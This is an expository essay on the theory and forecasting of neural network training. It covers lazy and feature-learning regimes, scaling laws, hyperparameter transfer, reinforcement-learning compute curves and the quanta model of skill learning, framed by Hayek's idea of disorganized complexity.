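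In a wide network, the kernel is a sum over many random weights, each of which has little effect on it, so it is almost the same for every seed. In the limit of infinite width, it depends only on the architecture. If the loss is the squared error and the steps are small, the kernel and the training data determine the final function. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can also accurately predict the average error on new data if they know enough about the structure of the inputs. So a network can learn from its data while its weights remain, for practical purposes, random.

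A lazy network's drawback is that it only reweights features it happened to have at the start. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but Simon and colleagues say every definition requires at least that the network's internal signals for a given input change during training. In the lazy limit, these signals don't change. Calculations based on this limit often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. However, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from weights that already contain learned features, is close to lazy.

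### Networks that learn features

Changing one scaling factor can end lazy training. Suppose each of the million signals is multiplied by 0.000001, one over their number, instead of 0.001. The random start then contributes only about 0.001 to the output. To raise the output by 1, training has to shift each neuron's signal by 1, which is as large as the signal's typical size, so the neurons change substantially and the network learns features.

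Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference. They trained a network with 200 neurons, its output multiplied by a constant, to imitate a teacher network with three neurons. Each input was two numbers. With a constant of 30, the weights hardly moved and the neurons formed no visible structure, although the loss fell. With a constant of 0.1, the weights grew and the neurons gathered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons.

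Mean-field theory can describe a network statistically even when the network learns features. In a very wide network with this smaller scaling, a theorist can track the share of neurons that have each possible combination of weights, instead of following individual neurons. Training changes these shares. The neurons can form specialized groups, which the theory describes by their sizes.

This works because a neuron in such a network responds to the others only through the total output, much as a farmer responds to the price of wheat rather than to another farmer's harvest. A shared cause like this would normally make an average harder to predict. But the total output is itself an average over a vast number of neurons, so in the limit of infinitely many neurons it takes the same course in every run. Given that course, the neurons still vary independently.

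A network with one layer of neurons also suits a statistical description because swapping two neurons, together with all their connections, doesn't change the function it computes. The function depends only on the number of neurons of each kind, where a neuron's kind includes the weights on its connections. By Hayek's definition, a one-layer network is therefore disorganized at the level of neurons, even though the weights inside each neuron may be highly organized, just as the body of each of an insurer's clients is.

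But the description is useful only if the share of neurons of each kind can be described simply. A neuron with a thousand incoming weights could be any of an enormous number of kinds, and a complete account of how often each occurs could be as complicated as the network itself. Hayek's point about the number of possible combinations applies here too. The statistics simplify the problem a great deal when the neurons fall into three clusters, but would not simplify it at all if every neuron were its own kind.

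Networks with several layers are harder to describe statistically, because what a neuron does depends on what the neurons before it have learned. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) proposes that training determines a probability distribution for each layer, and that each neuron's weights are a random draw from its layer's distribution. Two networks trained from different seeds end up with different weights, and the signals inside one are rotated relative to those in the other. Once one corrects for the rotation, the weights in corresponding layers should look like draws from the same distribution.

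In the simplest version, the distributions are bell curves in many dimensions, and all the learned information is in their covariances, which describe how the weights entering a neuron vary together. The paper found that in trained networks these covariances typically have low rank, meaning that the weights vary mainly along a few directions. One can interpret those directions as the features that the layer has learned. An individual neuron would then be a random mixture of features with no meaning of its own. The evidence for this version is limited. It appears too restrictive to describe all trained networks, and it held only approximately, for architectures that build in prior knowledge and restrict what the weights can learn.

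Large-scale regularities also appear in the weights of language models. Ding (2026), in *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training*, studied Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. The absolute values of the weights in several of its main components follow a Weibull distribution, a standard curve with a shape parameter and a scale parameter. The shape stays near 1.2 across layers, so training mostly changes the scale. Ding scrambled the word order of a text collection to different degrees and measured how well each token predicted the next. Ding then used this measurement alone to predict how much the scale would grow in runs that had been held back, with an error of 5.7%. These predictions were too high for computer code, and the result comes from one researcher working mainly with one small model.

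Even if Ding's formula held for every model, it would describe only the sizes of the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights within each component would leave their distribution unchanged, but the model would almost certainly lose its ability to predict text. The formula leaves out how the weights are arranged, which is the kind of information Hayek said statistics discards. The rainbow model keeps more of this information, because covariances record which weights vary together.

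### Correlations measured during training

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, measured how the neurons of a network become correlated as it learns. They mainly used a small three-layer network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to different images and computed the correlation between every pair. Strong correlations appeared within about 10 training steps and spread into an extensive web by about step 100. By the end of training, around step 200,000, the web had become smaller and more compact.

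The loss fell fast during the same early period, from above 2.22 to below 0.4. A network that gives equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of 2.30, so the network went from guessing to getting most digits right while its neurons were becoming correlated. After step 100, the loss fell more slowly and fluctuated more. A higher learning rate made the change come earlier, but the number of images in each batch made little difference.

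Liu and Wang interpret the change as a phase transition, like the point at which scattered links first join most of a network. This interpretation is less convincing than their measurements. Phase transitions normally become sharper as a system grows, but the rise and fall they found became weaker in larger networks, which kept extensive correlations to the end. They also report that the Frobenius norm of the correlations, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, grows faster than the number of neurons M, as M^(3/2) at the transition and M^(7/4) after training. No correlation exceeds 1 and there are M² entries, so the norm cannot exceed M. It could grow at those rates only over a limited range of network sizes, unless they defined the norm differently.

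These correlations measure how two neurons in one network respond together as the images change. Whether a property is predictable from one run to the next depends on how neurons or weights vary together as the seed changes, so putting these correlations into the variance formula would not show that a trained network's averages are unpredictable. Neurons can have the first kind of correlation without the second. In the experiment with three teacher neurons, two student neurons that gather around the same direction respond almost identically to every input, but in the mean-field limit their weights are independent draws from the same population.

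One would also expect correlated responses in any network that has learned to recognize digits, because two neurons that both respond to sevens are active on the same images. The measurements are good evidence that training creates structure in the neurons' activity, and does so early, but weak evidence about whether a network's averages are predictable.

### What the idealized limits leave out

No real network is infinitely wide. Simon and colleagues write that many theorists believe a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid of points. Much of the theory assumes this Discretization Hypothesis, as they call it, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet proved it or even stated it precisely. They write that a general benefit from finite size that cannot be obtained in any other way would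 refute it.

Theorists can also make a network infinitely deep in different ways, dividing each layer's contribution by either the depth or the square root of the depth. In the network designs used for language models, the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which matters more in practice. An infinitely wide network can fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, so the infinite-width limit with fixed data cannot explain how the loss changes with a network's size. To explain that, theorists have to let the network and its data grow together, and the answer can depend on the ratio between them.

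Many calculations also assume infinitely small training steps, so they miss the instability that real steps can cause. A network with the output wx, trained on one example where the input 2 should give 6, has the loss (2w − 6)². The curvature of this loss, the rate at which its slope changes, is 8. Each step multiplies the error in w by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate. The error shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size at each step when η is 0.05, but grows when η is above 0.25. In general, training becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η.

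Larger networks tend to approach this boundary by themselves. Simon and colleagues describe experiments that used all the data at every step, in which the greatest curvature in any direction rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to that value. Researchers can therefore make a simple and accurate prediction about a trained network. The curvature stays near this value because of feedback, not because of averaging over independent parts. Oscillations in an unstable direction push the weights towards regions where the curvature is lower. A regular quantity is therefore not enough to show that the system is disorganized.

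An experimenter can test self-averaging directly, without relying on any of these limits, by training several networks from different seeds at each of several sizes and checking whether the relative variation across seeds falls as the networks grow. A positive result holds only for the quantity measured. The loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, and it may depend only slightly on any one neuron. But if an ability depends on only a few dozen neurons, adding more neurons to the network does not by itself make that ability more predictable.

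## How precisely the loss can be forecast

Developers forecast the loss of a large network by training a series of smaller ones, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it. They need the small runs because nobody has a theory that gives a working language model's loss directly from its architecture and data.

The curve relates the loss to the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C (the number of arithmetic operations in training). For a standard language model, C is about 6ND. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

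In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls as a power law in each of these quantities. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put model size and data into one formula, now often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

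E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its data became, because a writer's next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had forecast the model's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

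### A worked forecast

The formula has five constants to fit: E, A, B, α and β. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A computer searches for the constants that minimize the error between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It squares small errors but gives large ones less weight, so that one odd run does not distort the whole curve. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the computer repeats it from each of 4,500 initial guesses, arranged in a grid, and keeps the best result.

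Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0, made up of 1.8 for E and 0.6 for each of the other two terms. These values are invented, but the exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, are the ones Hoffmann and colleagues published. If a developer makes both the model and its data a hundred times larger, which takes 10,000 times the compute, the second term shrinks by a factor of 100^0.3392, or about 4.8, to 0.126. The third shrinks by a factor of 100^0.2849, or about 3.7, to 0.162. The forecast loss is 1.8 + 0.126 + 0.162, or about 2.09.

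*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, refitted the formula to 240 data points. The model exponent barely changed, at 0.3478, but the data exponent rose to 0.3658, an increase of about four standard errors (the standard error was about 0.02). With the new exponents, the forecast in the example falls to 2.03. The refit also changed E significantly, so a full recalculation would divide the small model's loss differently among the three terms.

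Two fits whose loss forecasts differ by only 0.06 can still imply quite different model sizes, because the exponents also determine how developers should divide their compute between a bigger model and more data. According to the formula, the best model size grows with compute as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). With 10,000 times the compute, the original value of a, 0.454, gives a model about 65 times larger and 153 times as much data. The refitted value, 0.513, gives a model about 112 times larger and 89 times as much data.

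### Which small models to train

Developers often give each small model the same number of tokens per parameter, such as 20, because this ratio seems close to the best use of compute. Such runs cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Suppose both exponents are 0.35. If D is always 20N, the last two terms of the formula add up to

(A + 0.35B)/N^0.35,

since 20^0.35 is about 2.85 and 1/2.85 is about 0.35. Every pair of A and B with the same value of A + 0.35B fits the runs equally well. All these pairs also give the same forecast for a larger model with 20 tokens per parameter. They disagree about one with 200, which is a practical problem because a developer may want a small model that is cheap to use and train it on far more text than the ratio recommends. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) puts the remedy in its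 title, which is to vary the ratio among the small runs.

*Skaling* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of runs matters. It compares the Chinchilla law with a formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. On one full set of runs, the Chinchilla law accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the loss, but its error was about three times as large at the farthest extrapolation as between the fitted points. Fitting it to only an L-shaped selection of those runs made the error at the farthest extrapolation four times as large. The coupled formula reduced this larger error by more than four fifths, but with the full set it was hardly better than the Chinchilla law at the farthest extrapolation. A close fit to small models is therefore weak evidence about a much larger one, and a better formula does not always help.

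### What has to stay the same

Hayek's warning about two-variable laws applies to scaling laws, which hold only while other variables stay constant. These include the architecture, the kind of text and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and batch size that developers choose before training. Kaplan's power laws hold within one family of architectures, and researchers fit new constants for each dataset.

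Hyperparameters make the loss harder to forecast because the best setting for a small model may be a bad one for a large model. In networks set up the standard way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. If a developer kept the small model's learning rate, the large model would do worse than the curve predicts, and its loss alone would not show whether the scaling law or the tuning was at fault.

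Theorists have largely solved this problem for width. They write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c,

where η₀ is a constant to tune and c is an exponent to derive. They ask which exponents let a network keep learning features as its width goes to infinity, without its signals growing out of control. The resulting recipe is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, and it generalizes the scaling factor that separates feature learning from lazy training. If c is −1 for some layer, for example, a rate of 0.004 at width 500 becomes 0.0004 at width 5,000. Developers can then tune η₀ on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which they call hyperparameter transfer. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the limit of great width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. Later work has extended the approach to depth.

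A similar rule of thumb applies to batch size. In plain gradient descent, if a developer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same course. For the adaptive methods commonly used to train language models, theorists have argued that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

### When the text runs out

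The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new. Compute is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers may increasingly have to train on the same text several times. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested the law with repeated text in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), using five model sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and four amounts of unique text from 100 to 400 million tokens.

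If D stands for unique tokens, the formula makes a definite prediction. For two amounts of text, D₁ and D₂, the difference in loss is

B/D₁^β − B/D₂^β,

which does not contain N. A small model and a large one should therefore lose equally from having only 100 million tokens instead of 400 million. In the experiments, the large models lost more. This makes sense if a large model can more easily memorize a short text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Xu and colleagues propose a formula, also with five constants, that ties the effect of data to the size of the model. It predicted runs left out of the fit better than the Chinchilla law and two other alternatives, and it also did better on data from another research group. None of their own models was larger than 1.4 billion parameters, however, so the new formula has not yet faced a long extrapolation.

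The same experiments show how much the loss can change when model size and text stay fixed. A model with 257 million parameters, trained on repeated passes through 100 million tokens, reached a loss of 3.88 with the usual amount of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. When the researchers used much stronger weight decay and retuned the learning rate and the number of passes, the loss fell to 3.42. That improvement is several times larger than the difference between the two forecasts in the worked example. The researchers also added a second task, in which the model predicts the next token after some of the earlier ones have been masked at random, and estimated that this had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique text.

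Xu and colleagues therefore try to forecast the lowest loss that any choice of hyperparameters could reach. This is a sensible target, but no one can measure it directly, because a better setting may always exist outside the range searched.

### The shape of the whole curve

A scaling law of this kind usually forecasts only the loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied how the loss changes throughout training. They trained language-model architectures with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either the next piece of an image or the next move in a chess game. Each model trained for roughly as long as makes the best use of compute at its size. They then subtracted the irreducible loss from each curve, divided the result by its value at the end of the same run, and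 plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all the model sizes matched almost exactly.

If the loss follows the Chinchilla law, a short calculation explains this. The best division of compute is the one at which a little more compute spent on size or on data would lower the loss equally. At that point the data term is always α/β times as large as the size term, whatever the size of the model. Call this ratio r. After a fraction x of training, the data term is larger than its final value by a factor of x^(−β), and the normalized loss is

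(r x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1).

The result does not depend on N. If both exponents are 0.35, then r is 1, and halfway through training every model's reducible loss is about 14% above its final value.

This derivation works for a constant learning rate. In practice, developers lower the rate towards the end of training, which bends the curves away from a power law. Qiu and colleagues found that the curves still collapsed onto a common shape, which differed for each schedule, and that they matched even more closely than at a constant rate. For up to the last half of training, the normalized curves of different models differed by less than a single model's unnormalized loss varies between random seeds.

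The collapse gives the shape of a model's loss curve, but the curve's final level still has to come from a scaling law or from the run itself. The researchers divided each curve by the final loss of the same run. Much of the random variation late in a run is already present earlier, so the division cancels it, and a run whose loss was high throughout by chance looks normal. The collapse therefore doesn't show that anyone can forecast a model's loss more precisely than the loss varies between seeds.

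The common shape of the loss curves helps researchers find mistakes. In a simpler kind of network, Qiu and colleagues kept the same learning rate at every width instead of using μP, and the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. In the chess models, they made the amount of data grow too fast, as the 1.2 power of model size instead of the 1.02 power. The final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves no longer matched. They describe the experiments as small-scale, so how well the test works on commercial models is still unknown.

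### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not minimize the pretraining loss, so it needs separate forecasts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized chip) on the problem. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems they had held back. To the pass rate R they fitted an S-shaped curve,

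R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is compute in GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. A and B are not the constants with the same names in the Chinchilla law. If R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.65, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate reaches 0.475 after 5,000 hours, 0.58 after 20,000 and 0.63 after 100,000. The last 80,000 hours therefore add only about 0.05 to the pass rate.

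For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645. When the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so the forecast was about as accurate as the randomness of training allows. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extrapolated compute by factors of about two and three, far less than the factor of 10,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4's loss.

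The result depended on the formula. A power law fitted to the same stretch of the 8-billion-parameter run gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out everything before 5,000 hours, the power law gave 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645. They preferred the S-shaped curve partly because it did better on data like these, so its success on this run is less impressive than if they had chosen the formula without seeing any results.

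Each forecast also holds for only one recipe. In an early version of the method, using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Small batches looked better at first but led to a lower ceiling. Some recipes broke down. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the system was cutting off more than a tenth of the model's answers for being too long. A smooth curve fitted to the first 3,000 GPU-hours would not have predicted this.

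Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-shaped curve against a simpler formula in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. Over the first 200 steps, each formula explained more than 99% of the variation on average, and the two were often almost indistinguishable, so the fit did not show which would forecast better. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler formula's steady rise, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

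Cheng and colleagues also explain why the two formulas are so hard to tell apart. In a simplified mathematical model, training makes the network more likely to choose a reasoning strategy that works. Over a short enough stretch of training, both formulas are good approximations, and their error shrinks with the square of the stretch's length. The derivation assumes a single training problem and a network that has stopped improving at carrying out the strategies it chooses. It gives a reason to expect both formulas to fit well, but not to expect them to extrapolate well.

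Khatri and colleagues tested their curve on problems of the same kind as the training problems. When Cheng and colleagues did the same with mathematics, the forecasts were reliable, but they were much less reliable for programming and planning. The average over all the tests was steadier than the individual results.

### Learning mechanics

Most of these forecasts extend an already measured curve. Simon and colleagues want to replace such curves with a theory they call learning mechanics. It would use the equations of training to predict quantitatively how a network learns, what its internal signals and final weights look like, and how well it performs. They want to test every major claim with a simple experiment and to specify where the theory stops working. They hope it will, among other things, greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, provide tools for designing datasets, and give work on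 AI safety a firmer foundation.

The quantities in a network that follow laws most closely are typically aggregates such as the loss, but Simon and colleagues add that most large-scale statistics do not follow a simple and general law, "or at least don't seem to until plotted against the right quantity". Averaging over many parts is therefore not enough to produce a law. Researchers also look for regularities and publish the ones they find, so a list of known laws makes networks look more regular than they are.

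Some predictions have come from theory. Theorists derived the exponent c for the learning rate from an argument about infinite width, and experimenters then confirmed that tuned settings carry over from narrow networks to wide ones. Theorists have also calculated a lazy network's average error. Qiu and colleagues showed by derivation that the curves must collapse if the loss follows a power law, but they took the power law itself from experiment.

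Simon and colleagues write that no existing framework can reliably predict the scaling-law exponents α and β from the dataset and the architecture across realistic settings, although they see some recent progress. They treat predicting the exponents as a decisive test for any explanation of why the loss follows a power law. They also note that Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws for planets were empirical rules before anyone explained them.

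A developer who has trained twenty small models can forecast the loss of a larger one of the same kind. With a new architecture or a new mixture of text, the old constants may no longer apply, and the developer has to train a new set of small models to find out. A theory that gave the exponents in advance would be most useful in these cases, because developers could use it to compare designs that nobody had built.

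Even a complete learning mechanics would leave much of a network's behaviour for other sciences to explain. Simon and colleagues compare their programme, learning mechanics, to physics. They compare interpretability research, which looks for the features and circuits inside trained networks, to biology. They place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a third level, psychology, and say that learning mechanics is the farthest from it.

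## Whether a smooth loss curve shows disorganized complexity

The pressure of a gas follows a smooth law because it is an average over many disordered parts. A network's loss also follows a smooth law, but we can infer that it is the same kind of average only if nothing else produces smooth curves. The strongest support for this inference comes from a theory of scaling that identifies what the parts might be.

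### A smooth curve made of sudden steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn in quanta, discrete pieces of skill or knowledge that a network either has or lacks. One quantum might be the rule for continuing a numbered list, and another the fact that "time" follows "Once upon a". They assumed that the loss depends only on which quanta the network has learned, and that it learns the most useful ones first. They also assumed that some quanta are much more useful than others, in a regular way. With the quanta in order of use, the share of predictions that need the kth one is

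p(k) ∝ k^−(a+1),

where a is a positive constant.

Suppose every prediction needs exactly one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the prediction by a fixed amount Δ. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is Δ times the share of predictions that need one of the others:

remaining loss = Δ [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …].

For large n, this sum is nearly proportional to the area under the curve x^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a/a, so the remaining loss falls as n^−a.

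If a is 0.5, the most common quantum is needed for 38% of predictions. A network that has learned 100 quanta lacks the one it needs for 7.6% of predictions, and a network that has learned 400 lacks it for 3.8%. Quadrupling the number of learned quanta halves the remaining loss, because 4^−0.5 is one half.

The network learns each quantum suddenly, but late ones lower the mean loss only slightly. The 101st helps with only about 0.04% of predictions, so learning it removes about half a percent of the remaining loss. Once the network has learned n quanta, the next one removes a fraction a/n of the remaining loss, so the steps soon become too small to see on a graph.

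Having many quanta makes the loss curve smooth, but its shape depends on how common each quantum is. If a thousand quanta were all equally common, the loss would fall in a straight line. If each quantum were half as common as the one before, learning each one would halve the remaining loss, and the curve would be a staircase on the logarithmic scale that researchers use. The model's power law comes from an assumption about how common the quanta are in the text, and averaging alone would not produce it.

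Michaud and colleagues assumed that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The remaining loss then falls as N^−a. They also assumed that the training data must include some minimum number of examples of a quantum for the network to learn it. Rarer quanta need a larger dataset to reach that minimum, and the remaining loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). If a is 0.5, halving the remaining loss takes four times the parameters or eight times the data.

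If this is how language models learn, predicting their loss is very close to a problem of disorganized complexity. The loss is the sum of contributions from many parts, each of which changes abruptly. A forecaster needs to know how often the quanta occur, but not what they are or how the network implements them.

### How well the quanta model has done in tests

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that satisfied their assumptions. Each input was a string of 600 bits. The first 500 bits indicated which of 500 subtasks to do, and each subtask was to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits in the last 100 was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits does not help predict the answer, so the network cannot get a subtask partly right by using some of them. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law, with a = 0.4.

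The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the mean loss fell smoothly as a power law. The exponents differed somewhat from the theory's predictions. For the number of training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45, because the networks learned the rare subtasks faster than expected. The experiment shows that sudden drops can add up to a scaling law when the data is designed to have this structure, but it doesn't show whether ordinary text has it.

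For text, they used the Pythia language models, a family that includes the small model Ding studied. Across the six smallest of the seven models they tested, the mean loss fell as a power law of size with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it did not fit. The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, as their theory predicts. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, and they supposed that this was because most predictions use several quanta. They acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

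They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on each token. They grouped the tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, on the assumption that such tokens depend on the same part of the network. Many of the groups made sense, including one made up of cases where the model continued a sequence of numbers.

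If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law too. An exponent of 0.083 for the loss implies a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot of group size against rank. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They found the rough agreement encouraging but called the result tentative. The caution was justified, because the same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4.

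The two slopes imply very different scaling laws, even though they look close. Halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta if a is 0.083, but only about 18 times as many if a is 0.24. A measurement that cannot distinguish between these values is compatible with the quanta model but gives it little support.

The model also predicts that if the exponent for size is α, the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), which is always smaller. Researchers can check this against published scaling laws. Hoffmann's exponent for size is 0.34, so the exponent for data should be 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 of the original fit. But the refit gives 0.37 for data, which is larger than the exponent for size. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several earlier studies and found them too messy to show whether the prediction holds.

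On repeated text, Xu and colleagues' formula outperformed others, including one derived from the quanta model. Their formula also comes from the idea that networks learn separate skills, so its success is evidence against the assumption that size and data limit the number of quanta independently, but not against the idea of quanta itself.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the mean

Better evidence for sudden learning comes from looking inside a single run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025) trained a network with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. To get the tens digit of 257 + 168, the network must add 5, 6 and the 1 carried from the units. An output digit can depend on more than one skill, so the loss on that digit reflects how well the network has learned each of them.

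Training moves the weights in many directions at once, so Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the skills by splitting each change in the loss by direction. They chose a few dozen directions in which the loss had high curvature and calculated how much movement along each one changed the loss on each output digit. They then grouped digits whose loss had changed in a similar way at similar times. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit (units, tens and so on) but not carrying. Only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when the loss was split by direction.

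They repeated the analysis on a model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The groups corresponded to points of grammar, such as when to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss on some of these groups changed quickly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. In other cases, the losses on two groups moved in opposite directions. The model became better at phrases that restate a noun and slightly worse at similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, so the changes partly cancelled in the mean.

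The figures are less conclusive about how abrupt the changes are. Kangaslahti and colleagues reported that 35.5% of the groups in the arithmetic model had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off. But they defined the breakthrough as the moment when improvement accelerated most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The percentage therefore measures when the groups improved rather than how suddenly. Their graphs do show some rapid changes, although only in small models. The method requires many copies of a network saved during training, which would be expensive for a large one.

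The experiments show that the mean loss can fall smoothly even when learning is very uneven. This supports the quanta model, which requires sudden steps beneath a smooth curve. The comparison with a gas also requires the steps to be independent, which the experiments have not yet shown.

### Skills that compete and skills that build on each other

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that skills can interfere with each other even when they have nothing in common. They trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made little progress on the rare task until it had finished the common one, and then learned the rare one quickly, a pattern they named the Domino effect. They had expected the rare task to take ten times as long as the common one.

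They suggest that the learning rule explains this. Adam, the version of gradient descent they used, adjusts the size of its steps to the recent size of the gradient. An extreme version of Adam ignores the gradient's size and moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Suppose the common skill pulls a weight down with a strength of 1 and the rare skill pulls it up with a strength of 0.1. The weight moves down by a full step, and the rare skill has no effect. Once the network has learned the common skill, the downward pull disappears, and the rare skill moves the weight up by a full step, as fast as the common skill moved it down.

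In Liu and colleagues' Domino model, each skill is so much more frequent than the next that the network learns them strictly one at a time. Each skill takes the same time to learn, so the hundredth is complete after 100 units of time. In the quanta model, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. When a is 0.5, the hundredth skill is a thousand times rarer than the first and takes a thousand times as long to learn. The remaining loss falls as a power of training time in both models, but at this value of a, halving it takes four times as much training in the Domino model and eight times as much in the quanta model. When Liu and colleagues trained real networks on the artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, the best settings gave exponents between those of the two models.

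Skills can also depend on each other directly. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three tasks, which were to determine whether the number of ones was odd or even in a first pair of bits, in a second pair, and in all four bits together. The network learned the third task immediately after the first two, presumably by combining their answers. When Liu and colleagues changed the third task to use four bits that weren't in the first two tasks, the network took much longer to learn it.

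Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extended the quanta model to skills of this kind. In their version, how soon a network learns a quantum depends on how many examples require it and how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. They tested this on small logical tasks arranged in a tree, where the answer to one task was an input to the next. When the later task appeared only 1.1 times as often as the earlier one, the network learned the earlier one first. When the later task appeared five times as often, the network usually learned that one first, apparently by a direct route. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the change in learning order came from how often each task appeared.

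They also showed that a tree of dependent skills can produce a power law. Suppose each level of the tree has four times as many skills as the level above, and each skill is needed one eighth as often. The total share of predictions that need a skill from a given level then halves from one level to the next. Learning one more level multiplies the number of learned skills by about four and halves the remaining loss, which again gives a power law with a = 0.5. Nobody could tell from the loss curve whether the skills form an unconnected list or a tree in which every skill below the top depends on those above it.

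Minniti and colleagues checked the power law for size on networks of ten widths and measured exponents within 6% of the predicted ones. Their predictions for data were off by up to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted. They have not tested the theory on ordinary text. But even if language models don't learn this way, the example of the tree shows that a smooth power law is compatible with parts whose connections matter.

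Overlap between skills might help to explain the exponents seen in practice. If the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k, as it roughly is for words, then a is zero and the quanta model predicts an exponent of zero. Liu and colleagues simulated a system with more skills than adjustable numbers, so that improving one skill often helped or harmed others. With the same frequencies, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34, almost exactly Hoffmann's value for the size of a language model. They did not claim to have settled why real models have that exponent. Still, their simulation, in which skills interfered with each other, came closer to it than the quanta model did, which fits poorly with the comparison with a gas.

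### Explanations that need no discrete skills

Several theories explain the same power laws without referring to skills. The oldest uses geometry. Photographs of a face have millions of pixels but differ mainly in a few respects, such as the angle and the light. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) treats data as lying on a surface with a limited number of dimensions, *d*, and the network as covering that surface with small patches. A larger network has more patches, so each can be smaller and fit more closely.

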